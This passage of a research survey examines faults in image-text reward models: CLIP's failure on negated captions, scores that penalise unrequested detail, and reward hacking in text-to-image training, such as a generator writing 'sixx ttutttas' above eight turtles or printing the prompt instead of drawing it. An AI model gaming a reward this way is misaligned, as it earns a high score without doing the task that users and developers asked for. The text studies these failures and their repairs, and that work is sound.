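Sammani and colleagues criticize the retrieval scores behind many of these results. A caption such as "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight" fits many pictures, but the benchmark counts only one as correct and wrongly treats the others as mismatches. A model can also improve its score by finding kitchens more reliably, even if its handling of negation hasn't improved.

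A vision-language model checked whether each retrieved picture showed the right scene and whether it contained the object the caption said was absent. On NegBench's captions, CLIP's top-ranked picture showed the right scene 47.2% of the time, and showed the right scene without the object 40.3% of the time. For NegCLIP, an earlier model fine-tuned on captions with rearranged words, the figures were 62.0% and 53.1%.

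NegCLIP's apparent improvement on negation came almost entirely from finding the right scene. Among pictures of the right scene, 85% of CLIP's and 86% of NegCLIP's lacked the denied object. The version fine-tuned on NegBench's data reached 88%. These figures are all high because most pictures of a given scene lack the denied object anyway. A picture of a skateboarder rarely contains a handbag, whether or not the caption rules it out.

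### A separate module and a nudge

Other repairs leave CLIP's own weights alone. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just What's There*, added two small networks to CLIP and called the result CLIPGlasses. One estimates an embedding for whatever the caption denies, such as the dog in "no dog". The other sets a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. When a detector finds a negation in the caption, the score becomes

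$$S = s(\text{picture}, \text{caption}) - \lambda \max\big(s(\text{picture}, \text{denied thing}),\, 0\big).$$

The subtraction supplies the sign that contrastive training failed to teach. CLIPGlasses scored 96.6% on CoN-CLIP's own test, slightly below CoN-CLIP's 99.7%, but 34.5% against 25.7% on NegBench's COCO questions. That is still only about ten points better than guessing. (Xiao and colleagues report the same accuracy for NegCLIP as the NegBench appendix does, so they probably used the version of the questions on which the original CLIP got 16%.)

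They also report that CoN-CLIP lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 53.9% to 51.0%, while CLIPGlasses lowered it by less than a point. Park and colleagues instead found that CoN-CLIP raised accuracy from 62.0% to 63.1%. The two groups' baselines were eight points apart, so their setups must have differed, and it remains unclear how much ordinary accuracy CoN-CLIP loses.

Sammani and colleagues tried an even lighter intervention. The linear classifier they had trained defines a direction that points from affirmative captions toward negated ones. For a negated query, they pushed the encoder's internal values slightly in that direction at every layer:

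$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\, w.$$

Here $h$ holds the values at the final position, $w$ is the direction scaled to length 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.13. A larger $\alpha$ made the results worse. Since $w$ is the same for every query, it contains no information about what the query denies. The later layers presumably combine $w$ with the rest of the sentence.

They tested this on 900 short queries, such as a supermarket scene with a shopping cart but no cashier, searching 25,000 pictures. The strongest of their three judges gave these results:

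| Method | Negation examples used | Top picture correct | At least one of top five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 44.9% | 84.7% |
| CoN-CLIP | 228,000 | 30.7% | 63.8% |
| NegCLIP | 120,000 | 46.0% | 83.1% |
| CLIP fine-tuned on NegBench's data | 12 million | 53.1% | 88.0% |
| Steering | 4,000 | 54.3% | 98.0% |

Steering did about as well as fine-tuning while using a tiny fraction of the data. Its lead in how often the top picture was correct is uncertain, because the fine-tuned model scored slightly higher with the two smaller judges. On only ten queries for unusual scenes, such as a giraffe that is not outdoors, steering put a correct picture first for eight, the original CLIP for six and the fine-tuned model for five. Even with steering, nearly half of the top pictures on the main test were wrong, so none of these repairs makes CLIP reliable at recognizing what is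 absent.

### A reward for an empty street

NegBench's multiple-choice questions compare several captions for one picture, whereas a reward compares many pictures for one caption. The 3% result therefore doesn't prove that a negated target would favor the wrong pictures. It depends on whether the "no" is strong enough to reverse their order. These invented similarities show a case in which it isn't:

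| Picture | "people in the street" | "no people in the street" | "people" | "no people in the street" minus "people" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded street | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Empty street | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Blank wall | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Adding "no" only narrows the crowded street's lead from 0.08 to 0.03, so a generator trained on this target would still learn to draw people. At CLIP's usual scaling, if the scores were ideal, a gap of 0.03 would mean that people say "no people in the street" about 20 times as often of the crowded street as of the empty one.

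Subtracting the score for "people", much as CLIPGlasses does, ranks the empty street first, but the subtraction has to be moderate. If the developer subtracts three times the "people" score, the crowded street gets −0.43, the empty street −0.22 and the blank wall −0.19, so the generator would score highest by not drawing a street.

Some medical models rank images in the wrong order when a caption says a disease is absent. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*, scored chest X-rays against sentences of the form "There is no [disease]". A scorer should rank an X-ray without the disease above one with it. On the main dataset, three existing models did so 43%, 34% and 24% of the time, averaged over the diseases. The lowest figure is far below chance, though the paper describes the results as close to chance. It came from KAD, which ranked X-rays correctly 79% of the time when the sentence said the disease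 was present. If someone used KAD to reward an X-ray generator for matching "There is no pneumonia", the reward would mostly favor X-rays that show pneumonia.

Kim and Lee fixed this with multiple-choice training and a network that compares the picture with the individual words of the sentence. All three models then ranked at least 82% of the pairs with negated sentences correctly. On X-rays from another collection, PadChest, only one stayed above 50%.

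For everyday pictures, the best evidence comes from *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026), which compared six automatic scores with people's judgments of 600 generated images. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 100 when two rankings agree completely and −100 when one is the reverse of the other. For prompts with one affirmative statement, such as "a red cup", tau ranged from 20.5 to 49.1 across the six scores. For prompts with one negated statement, such as "a non-red cup", it ranged from −22.2 to 20.7. There were only 70 to 90 images of each type, so the individual figures are rough, but all six scores had a lower tau on the negated prompts.

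Three of the six, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, are preference models, so training on people's choices evidently doesn't make a score sensitive to "not" either. NegationCLIP wasn't much better than ordinary CLIP as a judge, reaching 16.6 over all types of prompts compared with 13.1.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained a generator on a negated target description, so nobody has tested directly whether the crowds would appear. But image generators already sometimes draw what a prompt rules out. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, gave six generators pairs of prompts, one asking for something and one ruling it out. In 8% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the generator, the thing clearly appeared in both pictures, so a reward that favored it would have plenty of examples to reinforce.

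The closest experiments change an image generator's text embedding rather than its reward. *SpaceVLM* (2025) removed the negated concept from that embedding and raised the share of correct pictures by up to 37% over other methods, on 107 prompts. Park and colleagues put NegationCLIP's text encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 without further training, and the share of pictures that correctly reflected the negation rose from 30% to 45%. When Elfatairy and colleagues tried the same encoder in version 1.5 on their own prompts, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%.

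When a scorer is used as a reward, it is simpler to keep negation out of its text. Gautam and colleagues gave their scorers only affirmative descriptions, using "lit lamp" to check a picture of an unlit lamp. Elfatairy and colleagues measured how wording affects eight vision-language models that answer questions about pictures. All eight agreed with people more closely when asked whether a bench is wooden, with "no" as the right answer, than when asked whether it is non-wooden. For one model, the negated question lowered agreement beyond chance from 69% to 50%.

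An affirmative question still leaves a loophole, because a picture with no bench at all also has no wooden bench. Elfatairy and colleagues therefore also check that every object named in the prompt is present. A reward for an empty street would likewise need two questions, "Is there a street?" and "Are there people in it?", and code that counts "no" to the second as a success.

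## Image rewards that mark down unrequested detail

Prompts for image generators leave out most of what a good picture contains. Someone who types "a cat on a windowsill" may love a picture that adds raindrops on the glass and a garden outside. If those details lower its fit score below that of a plain cat on a plain sill, the result is a false negative.

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, argue that CLIP makes this error systematically and that preference models built from CLIP and similar models inherited it. Their evidence is fairly good for CLIP but much weaker for the preference models. They also never asked people to choose between the plain pictures and the detailed ones, which leaves a large gap in the evidence.

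### From grading captions to grading pictures

CLIPScore, the best-known fit score for images, began as a way to grade captions. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, wanted to evaluate programs that describe photographs without first collecting captions from people. They defined the score as

$$2.5 \times \max(\cos(c,v),\,0),$$

where $c$ and $v$ are CLIP's embeddings of the caption and the picture. The cosines they observed ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so the factor of 2.5 stretches them to a range of roughly 0 to 1.

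On three collections of captions, CLIPScore agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures. But in one of the collections, the top rating meant that the caption described the image without errors, so the raters were judging how well the caption fit the image. Another test used pairs of captions written by people. When one caption was wrong, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption most people preferred 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, it did so only 56.5% of the time, slightly better than guessing.

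Comparing several captions for one picture holds the picture's detail constant. A reward for an image generator compares pictures instead, so differences in their detail can change the ranking.

### Rewards tuned on people's choices

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are preference models that started as fit models. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) introduced PickScore in *Pick-a-Pic*. They built a website where people typed a prompt, saw two generated pictures and chose one or declared a tie, then fine-tuned a CLIP model on about 584,000 of these comparisons. The score is still a scaled similarity between the prompt and picture embeddings, but the loss compares only the two pictures the user saw.

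PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 60.8% for the original CLIP and 68.0% for people who hadn't written the prompt. Guessing would get 56.8%, because ties earn half a point. The researchers also tried to keep part of CLIP's old task by training the model to score the chosen picture above pictures for other prompts in the batch. Accuracy fell to 65.2%, so training the model to judge relevance made it worse at predicting which picture users would prefer.

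It may seem odd that a similarity score can reward beauty that the prompt doesn't mention. A formula from Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, helps to explain it. They split a reward for picture $x$ and prompt $c$ into two parts:

$$r(x,c) = \bar r(x) + \tilde r(x,c), \qquad \bar r(x) = \mathbb{E}_c\,[\,r(x,c)\,].$$

A picture's score on a prompt is its average score over all prompts plus a remainder specific to that prompt. In PickScore, the average equals the scaled similarity between the picture and the average prompt embedding. If tuning moves all prompt embeddings a little toward attractive pictures, those pictures score higher on every prompt. A preference model of this form can therefore reward unrequested detail.

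HPSv2 was also fine-tuned from CLIP. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) describes the model's dataset, which contains 798,000 choices between pictures generated from the same prompt. ChatGPT removed strings of style words from the prompts. For example, it changed a prompt for a hyper-realistic Renaissance oil painting of the goddess Isis into a request for a regal depiction of her.

In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from BLIP, another model for images and text. Their network combines features of the picture and the prompt before producing a single score, instead of comparing two finished embeddings. Trained annotators rated pictures on fidelity, harmlessness and how well they matched the prompt, then ranked them, which gave 136,892 comparisons. On held-out rankings, ImageReward was right 65.1% of the time and CLIP 54.8%. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), the annotators'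 instructions made ImageReward's score depend more than PickScore's on the match with the prompt.

### Why extra detail might lower a score

Ba and colleagues divide the information in a picture $v$ into a part it shares with the text $t$ and a part that is extra, so that $I(v) = I(v;t) + I(v|t)$. They then suggest that CLIP's similarity behaves roughly like

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}.$$

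Extra detail makes $I(v)$ larger, which increases the denominator without adding anything to the numerator.

Suppose the prompt contains 4 units of information. A plain picture shares 3 of them and has 1 extra unit, so its score is $3/\sqrt{4 \times 4} = 0.75$. A rich picture shares more of the prompt, 3.6 units, but its 8 extra units lower its score to $3.6/\sqrt{4 \times 11.6} \approx 0.53$.

The formula is a heuristic. Ba and colleagues don't derive it from CLIP's training, and mutual information describes whole distributions, not a single picture and prompt. The formula also treats all extra information alike. Film grain adds a lot of information to a photograph in the technical sense, but there is no obvious reason it should lower the score as much as an elephant the prompt didn't ask for.

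CLIP's training objective gives a better reason to expect a similar effect. People can describe a picture in more ways when it contains more, which lowers its ideal score on any one description. Suppose "a red apple" makes up 30% of the captions for a plain photo of an apple but 3% of the captions for an apple on a crowded banquet table. The banquet photo's ideal score for that caption is then lower by ln 10, or about 2.3, which is 0.023 of cosine similarity at CLIP's usual scaling.

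On this account, a detail lowers the score only if people would mention it in a caption, so the elephant lowers the score but better lighting mostly doesn't. The score would drop even with a perfect encoder.

### Detailed pictures that nobody compared

To test their argument, Ba and colleagues took 360,000 short prompts from a later version of the Pick-a-Pic data. Each prompt came with one picture a user had chosen and one the user had rejected. Language models added fitting details to the prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a newer generator, drew a third picture from each expanded prompt. The researchers then checked how often each scorer ranked the pictures in the expected order.

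| Scorer | Chosen above rejected | Detailed above chosen |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageReward | 64.6% | 58.0% |
| HPSv2 | 67.0% | 71.6% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| Aesthetic score (sees only the picture) | 50.9% | 77.8% |

Only the first column of results reflects people's choices. For the other columns, the researchers assumed that the detailed pictures were better. Experts checked 1,000 samples for compliance with the requirements, not for preference, and 97% of prompts and 95% of pictures passed. PickScore's 75.4% could be right if a quarter of users would have kept the ordinary picture.

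The newer generator may also draw the requested subject better, which would hide part of any penalty for detail. A second test avoids this problem by using the same generator for both pictures. Each of six generators drew one set of pictures from 800 original prompts and another from expanded versions of those prompts. CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward then scored both sets, apparently against the original prompts. For all six generators, the average score was lower for the detailed pictures.

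The drop was much larger for CLIP than for PickScore, however. CLIP's average cosine fell by 0.007 to 0.029, which is 0.7 to 2.9 after multiplying by 100. PickScore's published scores already include a similar factor, and they fell by only 0.02 to 0.29. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.02 gives the plain picture a 50.5% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 0.29 gives it a 57% chance. Tuning on people's choices seems to have removed most of the penalty, and users might well agree with the small penalty that remains.

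An experiment with human raters suggests that people sometimes mark down unrequested detail too. Kirstain and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of 100 prompts, using 20 templates such as "breathtaking [prompt]. award-winning, professional, highly detailed". Raters preferred the picture PickScore scored highest to a random picture from the bare prompt 71.4% of the time, and to a random picture from a random template 82.0% of the time. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds for these choices, a random bare-prompt picture would beat a random styled one about 65% of the time. But generic style words are cruder than expansions written for each prompt, and the image generator was older.

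### What training on CLIP did

Ba and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, a faster version of the newer generator, to raise various rewards. With CLIP as the reward, the generator became much worse, and its aesthetic score fell from 6.29 to 5.18.

The generator trained on CLIP's reward mostly stopped drawing the right things. On GenEval, which tests whether requested objects appear with the right colors, numbers and positions, its score fell from 0.69 to 0.13. Its success rate on prompts for a single object fell from 99% to 38%. If the only problem were that CLIP favors plain pictures, the generator should have learned to draw plain pictures of the right things, so this looks like ordinary over-optimization and is weak evidence about how CLIP treats detail.

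The crash also depended on how long training continued. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on CLIP again in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* and reported results from the best point in the run, where the aesthetic score was 6.277, the same as before training.

The result for PickScore fits the theory even less well. Training on PickScore raised the aesthetic score from 6.56 to 6.92, and Ba and colleagues describe the pictures as more detailed, though with distorted styles and colors. If PickScore marked down unrequested detail, training on it should have removed that detail from the generator's pictures.

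### A cap and a second score

Their fix uses two scores. The ICT score (image-contained-text) is meant to measure how much of the prompt the picture contains, and to stop rising once the picture covers all of it. The HP score (high preference) rates the picture without using the prompt. The reward is the product of the two, so a picture needs to score well on both to get a high reward.

To train the ICT model, the researchers gave each ordinary picture the label

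$$\min\!\left(\frac{\text{CLIP similarity}}{\theta},\, 1\right),$$

where $\theta$ is a threshold, and they never let a rejected picture's label exceed the chosen picture's. Every detailed picture got a label of 1. Pictures paired with other prompts got 0, with a weighting meant to limit the harm from mislabeled mismatches. They then fine-tuned CLIP to predict these labels. They trained the HP model to rank the detailed picture above the chosen one and the chosen one above the rejected one.

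The cap is less effective than it sounds. An appendix sets $\theta$ to the lowest similarity that a picture covering the whole prompt could have. In the earlier example, if the extra information is at most 8, $\theta$ is $4/\sqrt{4 \times 12} \approx 0.58$.

| Picture | Similarity | Capped similarity | Share of the prompt covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rich | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

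The plain picture gets full marks and outscores the rich one, even though it misses a quarter of the prompt. The share in the last column, which the appendix gives as the real aim, would rank the two correctly, but it can't be calculated from the similarity alone. Giving every detailed picture a 1 in the training data avoids this problem by assuming the answer.

That assumption also explains much of the headline result. The ICT score, the HP score and their product all ranked the detailed picture above the chosen one 100% of the time. They were trained to do this, and because all the detailed pictures came from one newer generator, they could have done it just by recognizing that generator's look. On the pairs that people had compared, the ICT score was right 64.7% of the time, hardly better than untuned CLIP, while the product reached 66.4% and PickScore 74.8%. The paper's claimed improvement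 of over 10% relies on an average of three comparisons, two of which involve the detailed pictures.

In the test with six generators, the ICT score was higher for the detailed pictures from five of them, and the HP score was higher for the detailed pictures from all six, so the scores reflect more than the style of a single generator.

A study with ten annotators and 300 prompts is better evidence that the repair is useful. The annotators compared pictures for how well they expressed the prompt and how appealing they looked. The generator trained on the ICT score beat the original in 56.2% of comparisons, the one trained on the HP score in 70.9%, and the one trained on the product of the two in 67.3%. The generator trained on the product also beat one trained on PickScore in 71.4% of comparisons. The annotators usually preferred the new pictures, but the reason could be better color or composition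 rather than added detail.

Most of the gain came from the HP score, which ignores the prompt. Ignoring the prompt is less risky when the generator already draws most of what people ask for. In the *Pick-a-Pic* experiment with 100 pictures per prompt, where many pictures came from unsuitable templates, raters preferred PickScore's choice to an image-only aesthetic scorer's 85.1% of the time. According to the 2026 follow-up, both new scores also produce artifacts if training on them goes on too long.

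### Too much attention to the prompt, or too little

Later work gives other explanations for the older rewards' failings. *HPSv3* (2025) points out that the HPSv2 dataset contained generated pictures and low-quality real ones but no high-quality photographs. A model trained on it may misjudge excellent pictures because it has seen so few. The HPSv3 model therefore learned from a wider range of pictures, including high-quality photographs and the output of newer generators.

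Su and colleagues found that tuning a model on people's preferences can make it worse at checking a picture against its prompt, which is nearly the opposite of the fault Ba and colleagues describe. They gave each reward a picture and two captions, one correct and one incorrect, to test counting, spatial relations and the matching of attributes to objects. PickScore was right 63.8% of the time on average, worse than CLIP's 68.2%. HPSv3 scored 76.5%, while Qwen2.5-VL, the general vision-language model it was tuned from, scored 89.4%. The same tuning had raised agreement with people's choices from 56.6% to 66.8%.

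They explain this with the two-part formula. When people choose between two pictures for one prompt, the pictures usually differ in both beauty and accuracy, so a model can predict many choices from $\bar r(x)$ alone. Su and colleagues added training pairs with one picture and two captions. The picture's average score cancels in such a pair, because

$$r(x,c_1) - r(x,c_2) = \tilde r(x,c_1) - \tilde r(x,c_2),$$

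and the model has to learn which caption fits. These pairs can't teach it which pictures people like, so about three quarters of the training data remained ordinary human comparisons. The resulting model matched people's choices 66.3% of the time, close to HPSv3. When it picked the best of 50 pictures from a small generator, 64.5% of its picks passed GenEval, compared with 62.4% for the next-best reward.

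Whether extra detail is welcome also depends on the prompt. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a country road in an Impressionist style, where a generator may reasonably add flowers or a woman walking. The same additions would spoil a minimalist picture.

They trained FLUX.2-dev, a recent generator, on several rewards and had Gemini 3.5 Flash compare the results with the original version. Training only on a checklist of requested content removed detail, and the generator won 36.6% of the comparisons. The checklist doesn't penalize extra detail, but detail can still disappear if the reward gives the generator no reason to keep it. Training only on a preference model instead added generic embellishment.

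Combining the two recovered more of the requested content but sometimes added clutter. One prompt asked for children's toys that appear only as shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator also put a solid wooden horse on the table. Ban and colleagues therefore added a penalty for unwanted additions. Applying the penalty to every prompt flattened backgrounds that nobody had objected to. When they limited it to prompts that a language model classified as strict, the win rate rose from 60.5% to 64.2%. With PickScore as the preference model, the win rate rose from 52.0% to 58.1%.

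These figures come from single training runs and an automatic judge. With GPT-5.4 as a second judge, there was almost no difference in the first case (55.6% and 56.2%) and a larger one in the second (49.9% and 61.1%). People voted on the finished generator in blind comparisons on Arena's public leaderboard, where it rated 69 points above the untrained version, but they did not vote on the version that penalized additions for every prompt.

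## Image generators that write the prompt into the picture

Most unrequested details lower a picture's fit score, but words copied from the prompt can raise it, probably in part because of how people caption pictures. The caption of a shop sign or a book cover often repeats the words on it, so a picture containing the written word "cat" is more likely than average to have "cat" in its caption. CLIP's training turns this into a higher score, which is a false positive if the user asked for a picture of a cat. *StepX-OPD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Materzyńska and colleagues, who found in 2022 that CLIP's image encoder represents written words and visual scenes in the same space. They also found that image generators guided by CLIP spelled out the word they were supposed to depict.

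### Changes too small to see

Writing is at least visible. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, raised CLIP's score in a way that a viewer would hardly notice. They took an ordinary photograph and calculated how the score for a given text responds to each of the picture's color values. Then they nudged every value by the same tiny amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helped. If $g_i$ is the score's sensitivity to value $i$, the score rises by roughly

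$$\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 color values. If nudging each value adds a millionth to the cosine, all the nudges together add 0.15, which is a lot for a score that rarely exceeds 0.4. In the *FuseDream* example, the altered photograph looked almost identical to the original but had a much higher score.

The same thing happened in a search for pictures with BigGAN, an image generator whose output depends on a list of input numbers. The search started from numbers that produced a dog and adjusted them to raise the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score went up, but the picture still showed a dog, with slightly different colors.

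They fixed this by scoring many randomly altered copies of the picture (shifted, resized, recolored or with a piece cut out) and averaging the scores. A pattern of tiny changes then has to work on most of the copies to raise the average, which is much harder. With the average as the target, the dog soon turned into a white cat. The ordinary CLIP score rose about as much as it had without the averaging.

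This probably wouldn't stop a generator from writing. The word "cat" is still legible after someone shifts it, enlarges it or changes its color.

### Eight turtles labeled as six

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used a reward that didn't compare the picture with the prompt directly. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. They wanted pictures that matched their prompts better, without paying people to rate them, so they computed the reward through a chain of models:

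1. The generator draws a picture for a prompt such as "a dolphin riding a bike".
2. LLaVA, a vision-language model, gets the picture and the question "what is happening in this image?" and writes a short description.
3. BERTScore, a measure of similarity between texts, scores how much of the prompt has a counterpart in the description.
4. Training compares the score with the usual score for that prompt and makes the denoising steps behind above-average pictures more likely.

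This worked well for prompts that combined 45 common animals with three activities. The original model never produced a dolphin on a bike, but the trained model improved even on that prompt by carrying over what it had learned from easier ones. Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, though the prompts hadn't asked for that. Black and colleagues suggest that simple cartoons may be easier for LLaVA to recognize, or that pictures of animals doing human activities are usually cartoons.

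When prompts asked for a specific number of animals, the generator learned to write something like the number into the picture, and LLaVA relied on that text instead of the number of animals shown. In the published example, the letters "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles.

The mistake happened in the second step. BERTScore correctly scored a description of six turtles as matching a request for six turtles, but the description was false. A model that counted the animals and reported the lettering separately would have removed the reward for this trick. A better judge would therefore help here, whereas a perfect CLIP could still give some credit for writing in the image, because captions do repeat such writing.

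A simpler version of the trick appeared in vector graphics, where a model writes code that draws a picture. In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025), the reward for following a text prompt was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the prompt and the finished drawing. Wang and colleagues report that the failures listed in that paper include a model that printed the prompt as text instead of drawing the scene. A model can print a sentence with one line of code, which is far less work than drawing the scene.

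Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the generator already does sometimes, and generators do sometimes put text in pictures without being asked. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people rated about 24% of Stable Diffusion's pictures for one prompt, a photo of a human, as bad because text was prominent or had replaced the person.

### From 21 pictures to 218

The turtles are one example, with no figure for how often it happened, but Wang and colleagues counted how often it did in their work. They were mainly building a generator that follows instructions, renders text, pleases people and needs four denoising steps instead of forty. Existing methods first train several copies of a generator, called teachers, on one reward each. A student model then learns to imitate the teachers on its own half-finished pictures. In one of these methods, DiffusionOPD, the teachers' rewards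 were GenEval (the test of objects, colors and positions), accurate rendering of requested text, and PickScore.

The researchers started with the 2,048 prompts of the PickScore benchmark and removed those that specified text, named something that carries text, or described a scene where text is typical, which left 1,633. Each model generated 4,899 pictures, three per prompt, and an optical character recognition (OCR) program read any writing in them. A picture counted as repeating the prompt if its writing contained two neighboring content words or any run of six characters from the prompt.

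| Generator | Pictures with any text | Pictures with words from the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-Medium, original | 166 | 21 |
| SD3.5-Medium, Flow-OPD | 238 | 66 |
| SD3.5-Medium, DiffusionOPD | 699 | 218 |
| SD3.5-Medium, StepX-OPD | 304 | 94 |
| SD3.5-Medium, StepX-OPD with "precise teacher" | 298 | 84 |
| FLUX.1-dev, original | 177 | 8 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Flow-OPD | 276 | 54 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DiffusionOPD | 266 | 44 |

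Using DiffusionOPD to combine capabilities in SD3.5-Medium raised the share of pictures containing words from the prompt, from 0.4% to 4.4%. No user had requested those words.

The counting rule misses some cases. It would not count a picture with "CAT" across it, because three letters are too few, or one with "sixx ttutttas", which shares no six-character run with "six turtles". But some of the pictures it does count may be reasonable answers. One prompt begins "You can save up to 24 hours a week", which describes no scene, so a poster is about as good a response as any.

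StepX-OPD, the researchers' own method, trains the student to imitate its teachers and to generate pictures in four steps at the same time. It lowered the count from 218 to 94, but some of that drop may come from using fewer steps, since DiffusionOPD used forty. On a separate set of slogan-like prompts, where every model used four steps, StepX-OPD wrote prompt words into 82% of its pictures and a compressed DiffusionOPD into 78%.

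The "precise teacher" variant has the student copy the teacher's average direction over the rest of the denoising process, instead of its direction at a single moment. This added little to the training time. The drop from 94 to 84 could be chance, but on the slogans the share fell from 82% to 61%, which is much less likely to be chance.

### What the text teacher explains

The evidence mostly suggests that the writing in the 218 pictures came from one of the student's teachers, rather than from PickScore, a descendant of CLIP, rewarding generators for writing. That teacher had learned to render text by being rewarded for every requested word that the OCR program could read. The student copied this teacher on prompts that asked for text, and since the same network handles all prompts, the habit could spread to other prompts. No reward was computed while the student was learning, so it could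 not have been exploiting a score at that stage. It could only copy what its teachers did or apply it in the wrong place.

The slogan test supports this account. Wang and colleagues also wrote 100 descriptive prompts for scenes with nothing to write on. Six four-step models each generated 400 pictures from these prompts, and none contained words from the prompt. If writing words into the picture generally raised the fit score, it should have done so for these prompts too. The models seem to have added words when a prompt sounded like text that belongs on a poster. Even the compressed original model did this for 17% of the slogans, before any teacher was involved.

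However, a text teacher doesn't determine how much a student will write. Flow-OPD combined similar skills in SD3.5-Medium and rendered requested text nearly as accurately as DiffusionOPD (89% against 93%), but it repeated the prompt in 66 pictures, compared with 218 for DiffusionOPD. Flow-OPD has an extra teacher that keeps the student close to high-quality pictures, which might explain the difference. But on FLUX.1-dev, Flow-OPD repeated the prompt slightly more often than DiffusionOPD.

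PickScore may still have played a part through its own teacher. It gave no warning of the problem, since the average PickScore on the same 1,633 prompts rose by about 9% as the unrequested words became more common. A direct test would be to paint the words out of the 218 pictures and score them again. If the scores fell, PickScore was rewarding the writing, and if they rose, it was penalizing the writing but the generator's other improvements had outweighed the penalty.

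The vector graphics model and the turtles are still the clearest evidence that rewarding an image for fitting its prompt leads a generator to write words in the picture. These cases show that it can happen, but not how often.

### Distorted objects under every reward

Other faults depend less on a single reward model. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro, another image generator, separately on different rewards and compared the results. Two of the rewards measured how well a picture matched its prompt. Grounding DINO, an object detector, looks for the things the prompt names, while ORM, a fine-tuned vision-language model, judges the match as a whole. The third reward was HPS, the preference model tuned from CLIP, and a fourth run combined HPS with the detector.

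The match rewards produced simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle. That makes sense, since a detector finds a cow more easily against a plain background and scores it no lower than a cow in a meadow. HPS produced bright, oversaturated pictures that followed the prompt less well, and its training run began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Adding the detector made training steadier, but the colors stayed unnatural.

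Under all four rewards, the generators also produced bent tennis rackets, extra limbs and, in one case, a human body with a bear's head. To test whether the rewards could detect such faults, which they call artifacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had an artifact. A tie between the two pictures counts as half a point.

| Scorer | Clean picture higher | Tie | Flawed picture higher | Accuracy |
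|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward (new) | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

The match rewards and HPS have similar accuracies for different reasons. The detector gave both pictures the same score in 71% of the pairs, because a bent racket is still recognizable as a racket. When the scores differed, the detector was right 78% of the time. HPS always scored one picture higher, but its accuracy on this question was no better than chance. In training, a tie gives the generator no signal to fix the racket, whereas HPS would reward the flaw in some cases. It favored the flawed picture in 94 pairs, presumably because the colors or composition were more attractive.

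ImageReward did clearly better than chance, perhaps because its annotators rated fidelity before they ranked the pictures. HPS learned only from choices between pictures, and if both pictures have mangled hands, the choice teaches the model nothing about hands.

### A yes-or-no question about artifacts

ArtifactReward, the new detector, is a general vision-language model with a carefully worded question. It began with a plain question about whether anything in the image looked unrealistic. A program then found pictures that the model judged wrongly, had a language model suggest better wordings, and kept the ones that worked best on about 200 labeled pictures. The final version tells the model to look for faults such as irregular lighting and blending errors and to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

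$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}},$$

where $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers. If it gives "yes" 0.2 and "no" 0.6, the reward is 0.75. As with the empty street, "no" counts as success. The 80% may be somewhat flattering if the test pairs closely resembled the pictures used for tuning.

Hong and colleagues then added the detector to each of the rewards and trained again. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 1 on how well they matched the prompt, how real they looked and how attractive they were. These are the scores for the larger Janus-Pro model, with 7 billion parameters:

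| Training reward | Match | Realism | Aesthetics | Realism with detector | Aesthetics with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 | – | – |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

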